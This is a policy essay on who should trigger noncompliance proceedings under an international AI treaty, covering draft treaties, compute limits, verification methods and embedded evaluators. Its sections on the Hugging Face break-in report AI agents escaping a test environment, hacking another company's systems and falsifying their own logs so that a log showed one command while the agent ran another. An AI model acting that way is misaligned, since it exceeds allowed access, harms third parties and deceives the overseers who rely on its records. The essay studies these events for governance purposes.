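# Who should trigger noncompliance proceedings under an international AI treaty

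## The steps from a suspicion to the Security Council

Treaties that restrict dangerous technology usually provide for noncompliance proceedings, the formal steps by which a treaty body examines whether a state has broken its obligations and decides how to respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has taken North Korea, Iran and Syria through such proceedings and reported all three to the UN Security Council.

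Nothing comparable exists for AI. No treaty limits the training of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and no agency exists to police such a limit. Events in 2026 made the gap harder to ignore. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

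If states conclude an AI treaty, they will have to decide who may open a case against one of them and who can move that case towards the Security Council, the only body that can order sanctions binding on every UN member. The candidates are other states, the staff of a treaty agency, thresholds that take effect automatically, and whistleblowers in the AI industry. Choosing among them is difficult partly because "trigger" can refer to several different acts.

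### Five acts that "trigger" can mean

Strictly, a trigger is an act or event that obliges a treaty body to take up a suspected breach. The word is also used more loosely for the whole process from the first rumour to the Security Council. That process has five steps: noticing a possible breach, alleging it, investigating it, making a finding, and referring the case to the Council.

Suppose a company in State B is secretly training a model larger than a treaty allows. Somebody first has to notice. It might be an engineer at the company, the firm that sold the chips, the local electricity utility, the treaty agency's own staff reading a monitor, or an intelligence service in State A with satellite pictures of a new data centre. Noticing has no legal effect by itself, and whoever notices may do nothing about it.

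Alleging means putting the suspicion to a treaty body in a form that it has to answer. The people best placed to notice a violation, such as the engineer, often can't do this, because treaties between states generally give the right to complain to states. State A has that right but may still prefer to stay silent, perhaps because an accusation would show B how much A's satellites can see, or because A wants B to sign a trade agreement that month.

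The secretariat, a treaty agency's permanent staff under a director-general, normally investigates. Its inspectors ask for records and visit sites. They depend on B to let them in, and in many designs they also need permission from the executive council, the smaller group of member states that makes the agency's decisions between full conferences.

A finding is a treaty body's formal decision that a state is, or is not, in breach. Inspectors may establish that a building holds 50,000 chips and that a month of logs is missing. But governments tend to keep the power to decide whether this amounts to a breach by State B, or whether a company deceived a government that was trying to comply.

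Referral sends the case from the treaty body to the Security Council. It matters most when B refuses to return to compliance, since a treaty body can usually do little more than suspend a member's privileges.

The IAEA divides the steps among different actors. Under its Statute, inspectors report noncompliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, the IAEA's executive council. The Board makes the finding and reports it to the Security Council. Some of the information that prompts inspectors to investigate comes from member states' intelligence services, whose only formal part in the later steps is through their governments' votes.

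Who should trigger proceedings is therefore a separate question at each step, and a good answer for one step can be a bad answer for another. A false allegation wastes inspectors' time and embarrasses a government, while a false finding could bring sanctions on a country that did nothing wrong. So a treaty could consistently let a single whistleblower set off an inquiry but require a vote of states for a finding. Each step also depends on the one before it, so an actor who can block any step can stop the case. Letting anyone make an allegation would achieve very little if one government could stop the inspection.

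### Routes that need no AI treaty

Some of these steps are already possible under the UN Charter. Under Article 35, any UN member may bring to the Security Council or the General Assembly a dispute or a situation that might lead to international friction. The state need not be a party to the dispute, and the Charter sets no standard of evidence. Under Article 99, the Secretary-General may bring to the Council any matter he or she thinks may threaten international peace and security. Council members can also call a meeting, as France did when it convened the September session on AI while holding the presidency.

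Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can defeat a substantive resolution by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it. This veto does not apply to procedural votes, so a permanent member cannot ordinarily use it to keep a matter off the agenda.

The Charter routes can therefore reliably bring a matter to the Council's attention, but they guarantee nothing after that. António Guterres used Article 99 over Gaza on 6 December 2023. The Council met, and two days after his letter the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire. A state that suspected B of a secret training run could likewise bring the matter before the Council within days. The Council would have that state's intelligence and B's denial, but no inspection report or finding from a body that both states had agreed to trust. It can order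 an investigation under Article 34, but it has no standing staff who know how to audit a data centre. An AI treaty could mainly add the middle steps, investigating and making a finding, and give somebody a duty to start the process.

### Two drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The most detailed treaty language available comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California that thinks artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is likely to cause human extinction. Many governments would not accept that premise, but the drafts are still a useful model because they specify who does what.

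The earlier text is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which If Anyone Builds It published in September 2025 on the website for the book of that name. Its drafters say they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses. The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties, a technical secretariat and a 15-seat executive council. The permanent members of the Security Council hold five of the seats, and the conference elects the other ten for two-year terms, taking geographic balance into account. This copies the Security Council's membership formula, but without a veto. The council appoints the director-general and can recall him or her, which is a reason to doubt that the secretariat could act as an independent accuser.

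The limits apply to training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training below 10^22 FLOP is free of oversight. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a state must report the run before it starts, hand over the training code and accept monitoring. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a declared facility. States are responsible for these duties and must also prevent companies on their territory from exceeding the limits. A government that discovers an illegal run on its territory must stop and report it.

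Set against the five steps, the If Anyone Builds It draft distributes control as follows.

| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Noticing | States, through their own intelligence; the agency's monitors at declared sites; individual whistleblowers, who receive legal protection |
| Alleging | Any party, against any other party |
| Investigating | The secretariat, with the executive council's approval for a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) |
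| Finding | The executive council |
| Referring | No organ of the agency; a state may appeal to the Security Council |

The table simplifies the treaty text. An inspection can begin from the agency's own analysis as well as from a state's request, so the secretariat can raise a suspicion even though the complaints article mentions only parties. The power to make a finding is also less concentrated than the table suggests. Under the article on declared training runs, "the ISIA", meaning the agency as a whole, determines whether a run breaks the treaty. It must then give every party enough information to judge for itself. The definitions article settles part of the question in advance, because it counts unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Proof of the FLOP total would therefore establish most of what a finding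 requires.

The draft gives its council no express power or duty to send a case to the Security Council, even after the council decides that a violation has occurred. The council can require more monitoring, demand that a state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage by cyberattack and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft mentions an appeal to the Security Council only in a list of things that states should ordinarily try before Protective Actions.

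A state may take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" alone, before any finding, and the agency's council reviews the action afterwards. In an emergency, State A could bomb a data centre before any other body had investigated its suspicion. The clause relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter. That article concerns armed attack, and states have argued for decades about whether it permits force before an attack comes, with cases very different from a data centre in mind. The clause matters to the choice of trigger because a mistaken suspicion could lead to the use of force, which is far more harmful than an unnecessary inspection.

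MIRI's later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), keeps the main limits, monitoring training runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibiting those above 10^24. However, its executive council begins with only the United States and China, and can add members later. A technical body coordinates the restrictions and compliance checks. The paper favours a small council because these two countries host most frontier development and fewer parties can decide faster. It also gives special weight to the two countries' own intelligence-gathering, since it expects that neither will rely on an agency alone.

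Giving the United States and China half the seats each on the founding council is realistic about power, but it would make proceedings against American or Chinese suspects difficult. Detection would be strong because two large intelligence services would be watching each other, but a finding against either country would be hard to imagine without its consent. The council could act quickly on a suspect in any third country. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

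### What other proposals leave open

Beyond these drafts, most proposals concern the early steps. At the Security Council meeting in September, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted rapid reporting, along with common standards for measuring capabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, another leading developer, suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and systems that would let states evaluate frontier models. These proposals, as described in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), would make problems easier to notice. But an incident report is not yet an allegation against a state, and the article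 mentions no proposal for who would make one.

An analysis for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) covers the investigation step, using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. It concludes that no existing inspection model would work for an AI treaty without changes, so negotiators would probably need a hybrid. It leaves aside whether the United States and China would ever agree to one.

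*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September, comes closest to proposing a trigger in the strict sense. Its signatories want UN members to consider founding a global body that would write common standards, make it possible to check compliance, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Read literally, the quoted phrase describes an automatic threshold, a measurable condition that opens a case without anyone choosing to open it. The call is a one-page political appeal and understandably does not specify who would measure the capability, who would declare that a model had crossed the threshold, or whether the states that convened could find anyone in breach. These are the points on which governments would disagree.

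### A running example

The speed of a proceeding matters as much as its fairness, and a worked example makes it possible to compare speeds. In this example, other states suspect a company in State B of an undeclared training run on 50,000 chips, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second. The If Anyone Builds It draft rates an H100 at 9.9×10^14 operations a second, so the example assumes chips of roughly that class running at about 40 per cent of their rated speed, because large clusters lose time moving data.

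Together the chips perform 50,000 × 4×10^14 = 2×10^19 operations a second. Dividing each limit by that rate gives the time to reach it:

- 10^22 FLOP, where reporting and monitoring begin in both drafts: 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes.
- 10^24 FLOP, where both drafts ban training: 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours.
- 10^26 FLOP, the size at which California's 2025 law on frontier AI begins to apply: 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

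Fourteen hours is too short for any procedure that relies on people writing to one another to stop a cluster of this size from crossing the lower limits. The September 2025 draft gives an accused state 36 hours just to acknowledge a complaint, and by then the run would have reached 2.6×10^24 FLOP. A day later it would have passed the roughly 4×10^24 that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in early 2025. Such a procedure could still matter a good deal over the 58 days the company would need to get a hundred times further.

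If the building in the example is undeclared, B commits an earlier and slower breach by assembling the chips there before training starts. Fifty thousand such chips are about 3,000 times the cluster size that the draft allows outside declared facilities, and they would cost around $1.6 billion at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. Buying, shipping and connecting that many chips to power takes time, so a trigger tied to the chips has weeks or months to work, compared with hours for one tied to the FLOP total. If the building is declared and full of monitored chips, the suspicion concerns only what the chips are doing, and the innocent explanation is that they are running existing models for customers.

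### Where governments stood in late 2026

The United States has rejected the premise of an international agency. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council on 23 September that Washington "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. He urged other countries to pass their own laws. As long as this remains US policy, it rules out something like the 15-seat council. It is less clear whether it rules out a deal between two governments. Washington and Beijing are setting up an AI hotline, according to a headline in the Berliner Zeitung, but a hotline only carries warnings and questions and gives neither side the power to inspect or make findings.

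The Finnish-Norwegian call started with 22 signatories representing 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the European Commission. Neither the United States nor China signed, and Britain, France, Italy and Poland were also missing at the launch, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which draws on Politico. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, said he would personally prefer a body like the IAEA inside the UN, but wanted to keep other forms open so that nobody rejected the idea merely for its UN label. By November the list had grown to 32 states and the Commission, according to a UN envoy in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, but the page is an aggregator's rewrite and the figure may be wrong.

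France has gathered support for a separate Paris Call for AI Security. Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders backed it, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Governments can restrict market access without the Security Council, so no member could veto the sanction. But governments with their own AI industries to protect would then decide who had complied.

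The newest initiative came on 23 November at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, where Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to set up independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework is not meant to be a treaty, so a state that ignored it would not be breaching an obligation. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, described it in the HeadTopics account as a structure on which countries could build their own safety institutions. The Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the one-year deadline will come under his successor, who will also inherit the power to write to the Security Council under Article 99.

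## Who holds the evidence about AI activity

Detecting a breach of an AI treaty usually depends on information held by a company. If State A suspects a breach at the 50,000-chip cluster in State B, it may learn from satellites and spies that the building exists, uses a lot of electricity and received chips. Only the operator knows whether those chips trained a model last month or answered customers' questions. The table compares six kinds of evidence and the candidate triggers that could obtain each one.

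| Evidence | Who holds it | Who else can observe it | How easy it is to alter | Triggers that could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip locations and sales | Chip makers, resellers, data-centre owners | Customs and export-control officials; inspectors counting chips on site | Hard for sales, since buyer and seller both keep records; smuggling avoids the records | Complaining states; secretariat; automatic threshold |
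| Power draw | Operator and electricity supplier | Satellites, roughly; meters on site | Hard to hide at scale, easy to explain away | Complaining states; secretariat; automatic threshold |
| Workload logs | Operator or cloud provider | Almost nobody without the operator's consent | Easy, unless tamper-resistant hardware writes them | Secretariat with access rights; automatic threshold with a live feed; whistleblowers |
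| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Developer | Anyone with a copy; customers see only the model's behaviour | Easy to hide, delete or swap for another model's | Secretariat with access rights; whistleblowers |
| Internal test results | Developer | Evaluators whom the developer admits | Easy to report selectively | Developer reports; whistleblowers; automatic threshold if reporting is compulsory |
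| What staff know | Employees, former employees, contractors | Intelligence services, interviewers, journalists | Nobody can delete it, but people lie, forget and take fright | Whistleblowers; secretariat interviews; complaining states, through spies |

Outsiders can see chips and electricity best, but these show only what a company could have done. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and the servers and cooling around it roughly double that, so the cluster in the example would need around 70 megawatts. B could hardly hide such a load from its own grid operator, but it could truthfully say that serving customers also uses a great deal of power.

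Chips are easier to track than data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory, because few companies make them and because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites. An agency that looked only for very large data centres could miss such a run.

A model's weights show its size and let a tester measure its abilities, but they do not record how many operations went into training it. B could also hand over the wrong model. Scher and Thiergart list confirming that the tester has the right model among the main difficulties, and suggest running the test inside a sealed part of the chip that executes only code both sides have approved.

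Test results would matter most under a treaty with capability thresholds, the kind of treaty the Finnish-Norwegian call seems to refer to. Developers already share some test results. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used AI. Each company then approved what METR could disclose about that company.

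Since treaties generally reserve the right to complain for states, it belongs to the actors with the poorest view of this evidence.

### Getting evidence out without the secrets

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections could determine whether a tremor was a bomb or an earthquake, but they could also be used for spying. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy. The article describes a similar risk for AI, where a monitor checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

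One way round this is to check a declaration by sampling. The operator submits a register of everything its chips did in a month. A verifier picks entries at random, reruns them in a data centre that both sides trust, and compares the results. The operator must then show that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a banned run. Scher and Thiergart call this method compute accounting.

In this example, B would have to account for more than 98 per cent of its chip time to rule out a single banned run. The cluster has 50,000 × 720 = 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At its working speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 694,000 of them, or 1.9 per cent. If the chips could somehow work at their full rated speed, the run would take 0.8 per cent. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would be far easier to check, because a run of that size would occupy the whole cluster for 58 days.

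Finding a false entry takes less effort. If B listed the banned run as customer traffic, the false entries would make up 1.9 per cent of the register, and checking about 155 equal slices drawn at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. That assumes rerunning a slice always reveals a false entry, which nobody can yet guarantee. It also assumes the trusted data centre exists, which Scher and Thiergart describe as "a tall order".

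Sensors could reduce reliance on operators' declarations. Servers around the world could estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to answer their signals, though anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers. Devices beside the chips could record traffic between chips or measure power use. Scher and Thiergart also favor a cruder method that needs no access to a company's code, limiting the data that can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still serve text to customers but could not usefully join a larger training run.

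Inspectors could start much sooner. They would count chips, install cameras and check that declared chips stay where they are. They would also see much that has nothing to do with the treaty, so the inspected side would want managed access, meaning rules that let it shield unrelated secrets.

### Six layers, three of them ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts these methods into six layers, each meant to give largely independent assurance. It is a working paper for the research organisation RAND, based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and had not gone through formal peer review.

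| Layer | What it would provide | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Traces of what each chip did, for confidential analysis | Research; basic features are common, but insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | Research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | A check that the declared work adds up to the computing done | Research; probably needs separate trusted clusters |
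| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | Ready |
| Interviews of personnel | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Little preparation needed |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals, cyber operations | In use, but hard for third parties to verify |

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. They expect that evaders could get around the three hardware layers until research makes substantial progress, and they say it is unclear how effective the three human layers are. How well interviews and whistleblowing work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, so a state that can intimidate engineers' families has an advantage in evading them.

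The study is also narrower in scope than the draft treaties' limits, since it concerns thousands of chips running for several months. The 58-day run to 10^26 FLOP comes close to that, but the 14-hour run to 10^24 FLOP is far outside it.

So a treaty signed in the next few years would at first rely on evidence from people. Whistleblowers, states with good intelligence services and a secretariat allowed to interview staff would therefore be better placed to trigger proceedings. An automatic threshold would be the least suitable trigger, because it needs measurements that both sides accept and that don't constantly raise false alarms.

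### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes Amodei's pledge in order to attack it.

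Anthropic has gone further than the other company. It named the consultancy Accenture as its first partner on 18 September, and conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture is an awkward choice of independent examiner. The two firms have had a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had published an open letter against commercial ties of this kind.

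On 15 October Anthropic announced stronger terms for METR, an outside evaluator. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

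OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each has a defined task. Transluce has a six-week pilot reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and METR will concentrate on the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman promised. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the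 arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls short of the September pledge.

The restrictions on conversation matter more because OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

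This kind of access can reveal evidence that is unavailable any other way. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to gain from wider use of embedded evaluators, but the dates support its argument because the models were still under internal evaluation when the break-in happened.

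For treaty purposes, the arrangement has two gaps. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and the same is true of every evaluator on the list. The evaluators also have no obligations to any government. Their findings go to the company and, in part, to the public. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, and its examples of commercially sensitive information include computing and training information, which a compute threshold depends on. A treaty could close both gaps by having governments guarantee the evaluators' access and by requiring evaluators to report suspected breaches to the secretariat. China would have to accept the same arrangement inside its own companies.

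### What outsiders could see of the Hugging Face break-in

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best available test of who would hold the evidence in a real case. The company detected the intrusion itself when its AI-assisted monitoring connected several warning signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous agents and said the company did not know which model powered them.

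OpenAI had earlier evidence but did not grasp its importance. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of a software repository. They shut that installation down and fixed some weaknesses, and testing resumed on 7 July. The activity that led to Hugging Face began the next day.

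Identifying the attacker required both companies' records. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. Two days later another alert led OpenAI staff to an account on an outside service where the agents had stored files, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in those files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made its findings public on 21 July, but its first account of how the agents got in differed materially from Hugging Face's, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted.

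During the days in between, no state could have made a useful complaint, because nobody outside the two companies could say whose agents these were. If the victim had been less capable, or the developer less willing to exchange information, the attack might still be unattributed.

The outside investigation came next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out what they had to work with:

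- OpenAI supplied 1.2 million entries from the message board that the agents had improvised, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. The investigators could ask for more but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- They could not query the unreleased model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.
- OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information. The agreed scope left out whether the behaviour fitted a wider pattern and whether OpenAI had responded well.

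In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in November, California's attorney general says the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

To test the records against each other, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. This is a good check for gaps in one set of records, but it can't reveal something missing from both, and both came from OpenAI. OpenAI also selected the first batch of about 285 transcripts. The investigators substantially revised their report after the company invited them back and gave them more.

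They also found that the agents had tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, the log showed one command while the agent ran another. Every case they found was a small and obvious test, and the records covered the agents' actions, not the chips' total computing. Still, an agency that relied on logs would have to collect them somewhere the monitored model can't write to.

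### When a company's breach counts as the state's

States, not companies, are the parties to a treaty, so a treaty body that has identified a company must still connect it to a government, which is difficult under general international law. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a private party's conduct counts as the state's if that party acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The International Court of Justice reads "control" strictly. In 1986 it declined to hold the United States responsible for the Contra rebels' abuses in Nicaragua, although the United States had financed, trained and armed them, because the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations concerned.

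Under this rule, State A would have to prove that State B's government directed the secret training run. The proof would be in ministry files, which are harder to obtain than any of the evidence in the table. A government that wanted to cheat would use a private company.

Treaties can set a different rule. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires governments to prevent illegal runs, so the breach is the government's own failure to do so. The accusing government then has to show what the accused government knew or should have known, and what it did about it. A government whose grid supplies 70 megawatts to one building can't easily claim it didn't know the building existed, though it may not have known what the chips inside were doing.

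The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their national activities in space, whether a public agency or a company carries them out, and requires them to authorise and supervise the companies. Under an equivalent clause for AI, a state alleging a breach would have to prove only that the training run took place, not that the government was involved. The clause would also give every government a strong reason to watch its developers. But it would treat a government that a company deceived like one that helped the company, so the consequences would have to distinguish between them even if the finding of noncompliance did not.

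The rules give different answers for the Hugging Face case. Nothing suggests that the US government ordered the attack or knew of it, so under the general rule it was not an act of the United States. Under a duty to prevent, responsibility would depend on whether the United States had required adequate containment. Under the space rule, the United States would be responsible because the operator was American.

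A duty to prevent, combined with formal notice, seems the better option. Once the secretariat tells B what it suspects, B can no longer claim it did not know, and failing to investigate and stop the run becomes a breach that outsiders can observe. If notice came too late to prevent a short run, B could still have to secure the resulting model.

Splitting a training run across states would evade all of these rules unless the treaty counts the parts together. Suppose companies in three states each contribute 4×10^23 FLOP to one model. The total is 1.2×10^24, above the ban threshold in both MIRI drafts, but no single state has hosted enough of the run to reach it. The treaty would need to require each government to report its share to a body that can add them up.

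### Counting a refusal against a state

If companies in state B hold the decisive records, B's easiest defence is to withhold them. Baker and colleagues mention in a footnote that a treaty could presume a state is in breach if it doesn't cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a procedural violation. The IAEA's Board came close to this in 1993, when it found North Korea in noncompliance after the country refused inspectors access to two sites.

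The argument for a presumption is that without one, states benefit from secrecy. International courts have some sympathy with this argument. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, over mines that had damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state without access to another's territory may rely more freely on indirect evidence. But it required that the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. The Court also refused to hold it against Britain that it had withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy.

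How much a refusal proves depends on how often innocent states would refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance that B is cheating, and that nine in ten cheating states would keep their logs closed, as would three in ten honest states, to protect their companies' methods. A refusal then raises the chance that B is cheating to only about 14 per cent. If the treaty offered a confidential check, such as rerunning samples in a trusted data centre, and only one in twenty honest states still refused, a refusal would raise that chance to about 49 per cent. That is still too low to support a finding that a banned run took place, though ample for demanding an inspection.

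A presumption of guilt would therefore be unsafe, at least until the hardware and trusted data centres exist. It would be sounder to treat B's refusal as a breach of its duty to cooperate, which can be proved without secret evidence. The consequence could be closer monitoring, with sanctions only if B kept refusing. The treaty would have to list in advance the records that a state must open, and the secretariat should make the request, since a rival could otherwise demand something it knew B would never hand over. The list would also need care, since even METR, with the most access that any developer has announced, may not see Anthropic's model architecture or customer data.

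Missing records should be treated separately from refusals to provide them, because honest developers can have gaps in their records too. Most of the transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues lacked small pieces, partly because the agents' working environments had reset, and the investigators saw no sign that the company had removed anything. If companies had to keep specified logs for a fixed period, it would at least be clear which gaps a government has to explain.

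## Complaints by states

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has one of the most detailed procedures for one government to formally accuse another of noncompliance. Scher and colleagues borrowed from it for the complaints article of their draft AI treaty.

### From a question to an inspection

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that doubts another member's compliance should, whenever possible, first send it a formal request for clarification. The other state must respond within ten days with enough information to settle the doubt and an explanation of how the information settles it.

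The complainant can put the question directly, which keeps the matter between two governments, or go through the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's agency. The second route has more steps:

1. The council forwards the question within 24 hours, through the director-general.
2. The accused state answers within ten days, and the council passes the answer on within another 24 hours.
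3. If the complainant finds the answer inadequate, it can have the council ask again. The council may call on the director-general to assemble a group of experts, who write a factual report.
4. If the complainant is still dissatisfied, it can request a special session of the council, which may recommend any measure it thinks appropriate.

The council has to tell all 193 members about each request, which puts the accused state under some public pressure. The complainant may ask for a special session of the full conference if the matter is not resolved within 60 days, or sooner if it thinks the matter is urgent. A state under suspicion can also ask the council to clear up doubts about its own conduct.

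A member can skip these steps and request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. It sends the request to the council and the director-general at the same time, with the information behind its suspicion. The director-general checks that the request is complete and gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. The inspection doesn't need the council's approval, but the council can cancel it. The accused state has a right to managed access. Under the convention's Verification Annex, it can also take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, and they can watch the exits while they wait.

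Their report sets out the facts they established and how much access they received. Both governments comment on it, and the council then considers whether a breach occurred and whether the complainant abused its right.

A state may answer a complaint on time without resolving it. In October 2021, 45 members sent Russia questions about the nerve-agent poisoning of opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within the ten days allowed, denied responsibility and sent its own questions to several of those members. None of the 45 then requested a challenge inspection.

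No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection of another member in the treaty's first 28 years. The Biological Weapons Convention had 190 parties by the end of 2025, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, and its members used their right to complain to the Security Council once in that treaty's first 47 years.

### The AI draft's faster timetable

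Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a complaining state notifies the accused state, the director-general and the executive council together. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't resolve the matter, the complainant may ask the council to help adjudicate. The council can share information it already holds, have the technical staff compile documents, or hold closed technical sessions.

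It can also order a challenge inspection. The accused state then has 24 hours to open the site, during which officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving it. Scher and colleagues chose five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they suspect even five may be too many. They hope a fast procedure will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before attacking a data centre.

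The draft sets no deadline for the council's decision, and every council member (at first, the United States and China) must agree to an inspection. The accused state and the complainant must also both approve the inspectors.

The table applies the two timetables to the undeclared run on 50,000 chips in State B, assuming that State A complains when the run starts, B uses all the time it is allowed, and the AI council takes one day to agree. The figures for the chemical rules exclude the time needed to check the request and assemble a team.

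| Point in the procedure | Chemical Weapons Convention | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| B must acknowledge the complaint | No separate deadline | Day 1.5; 2.6×10^24 FLOP |
| B must explain itself | Day 10; 1.7×10^25 FLOP | Day 5; 8.6×10^24 FLOP |
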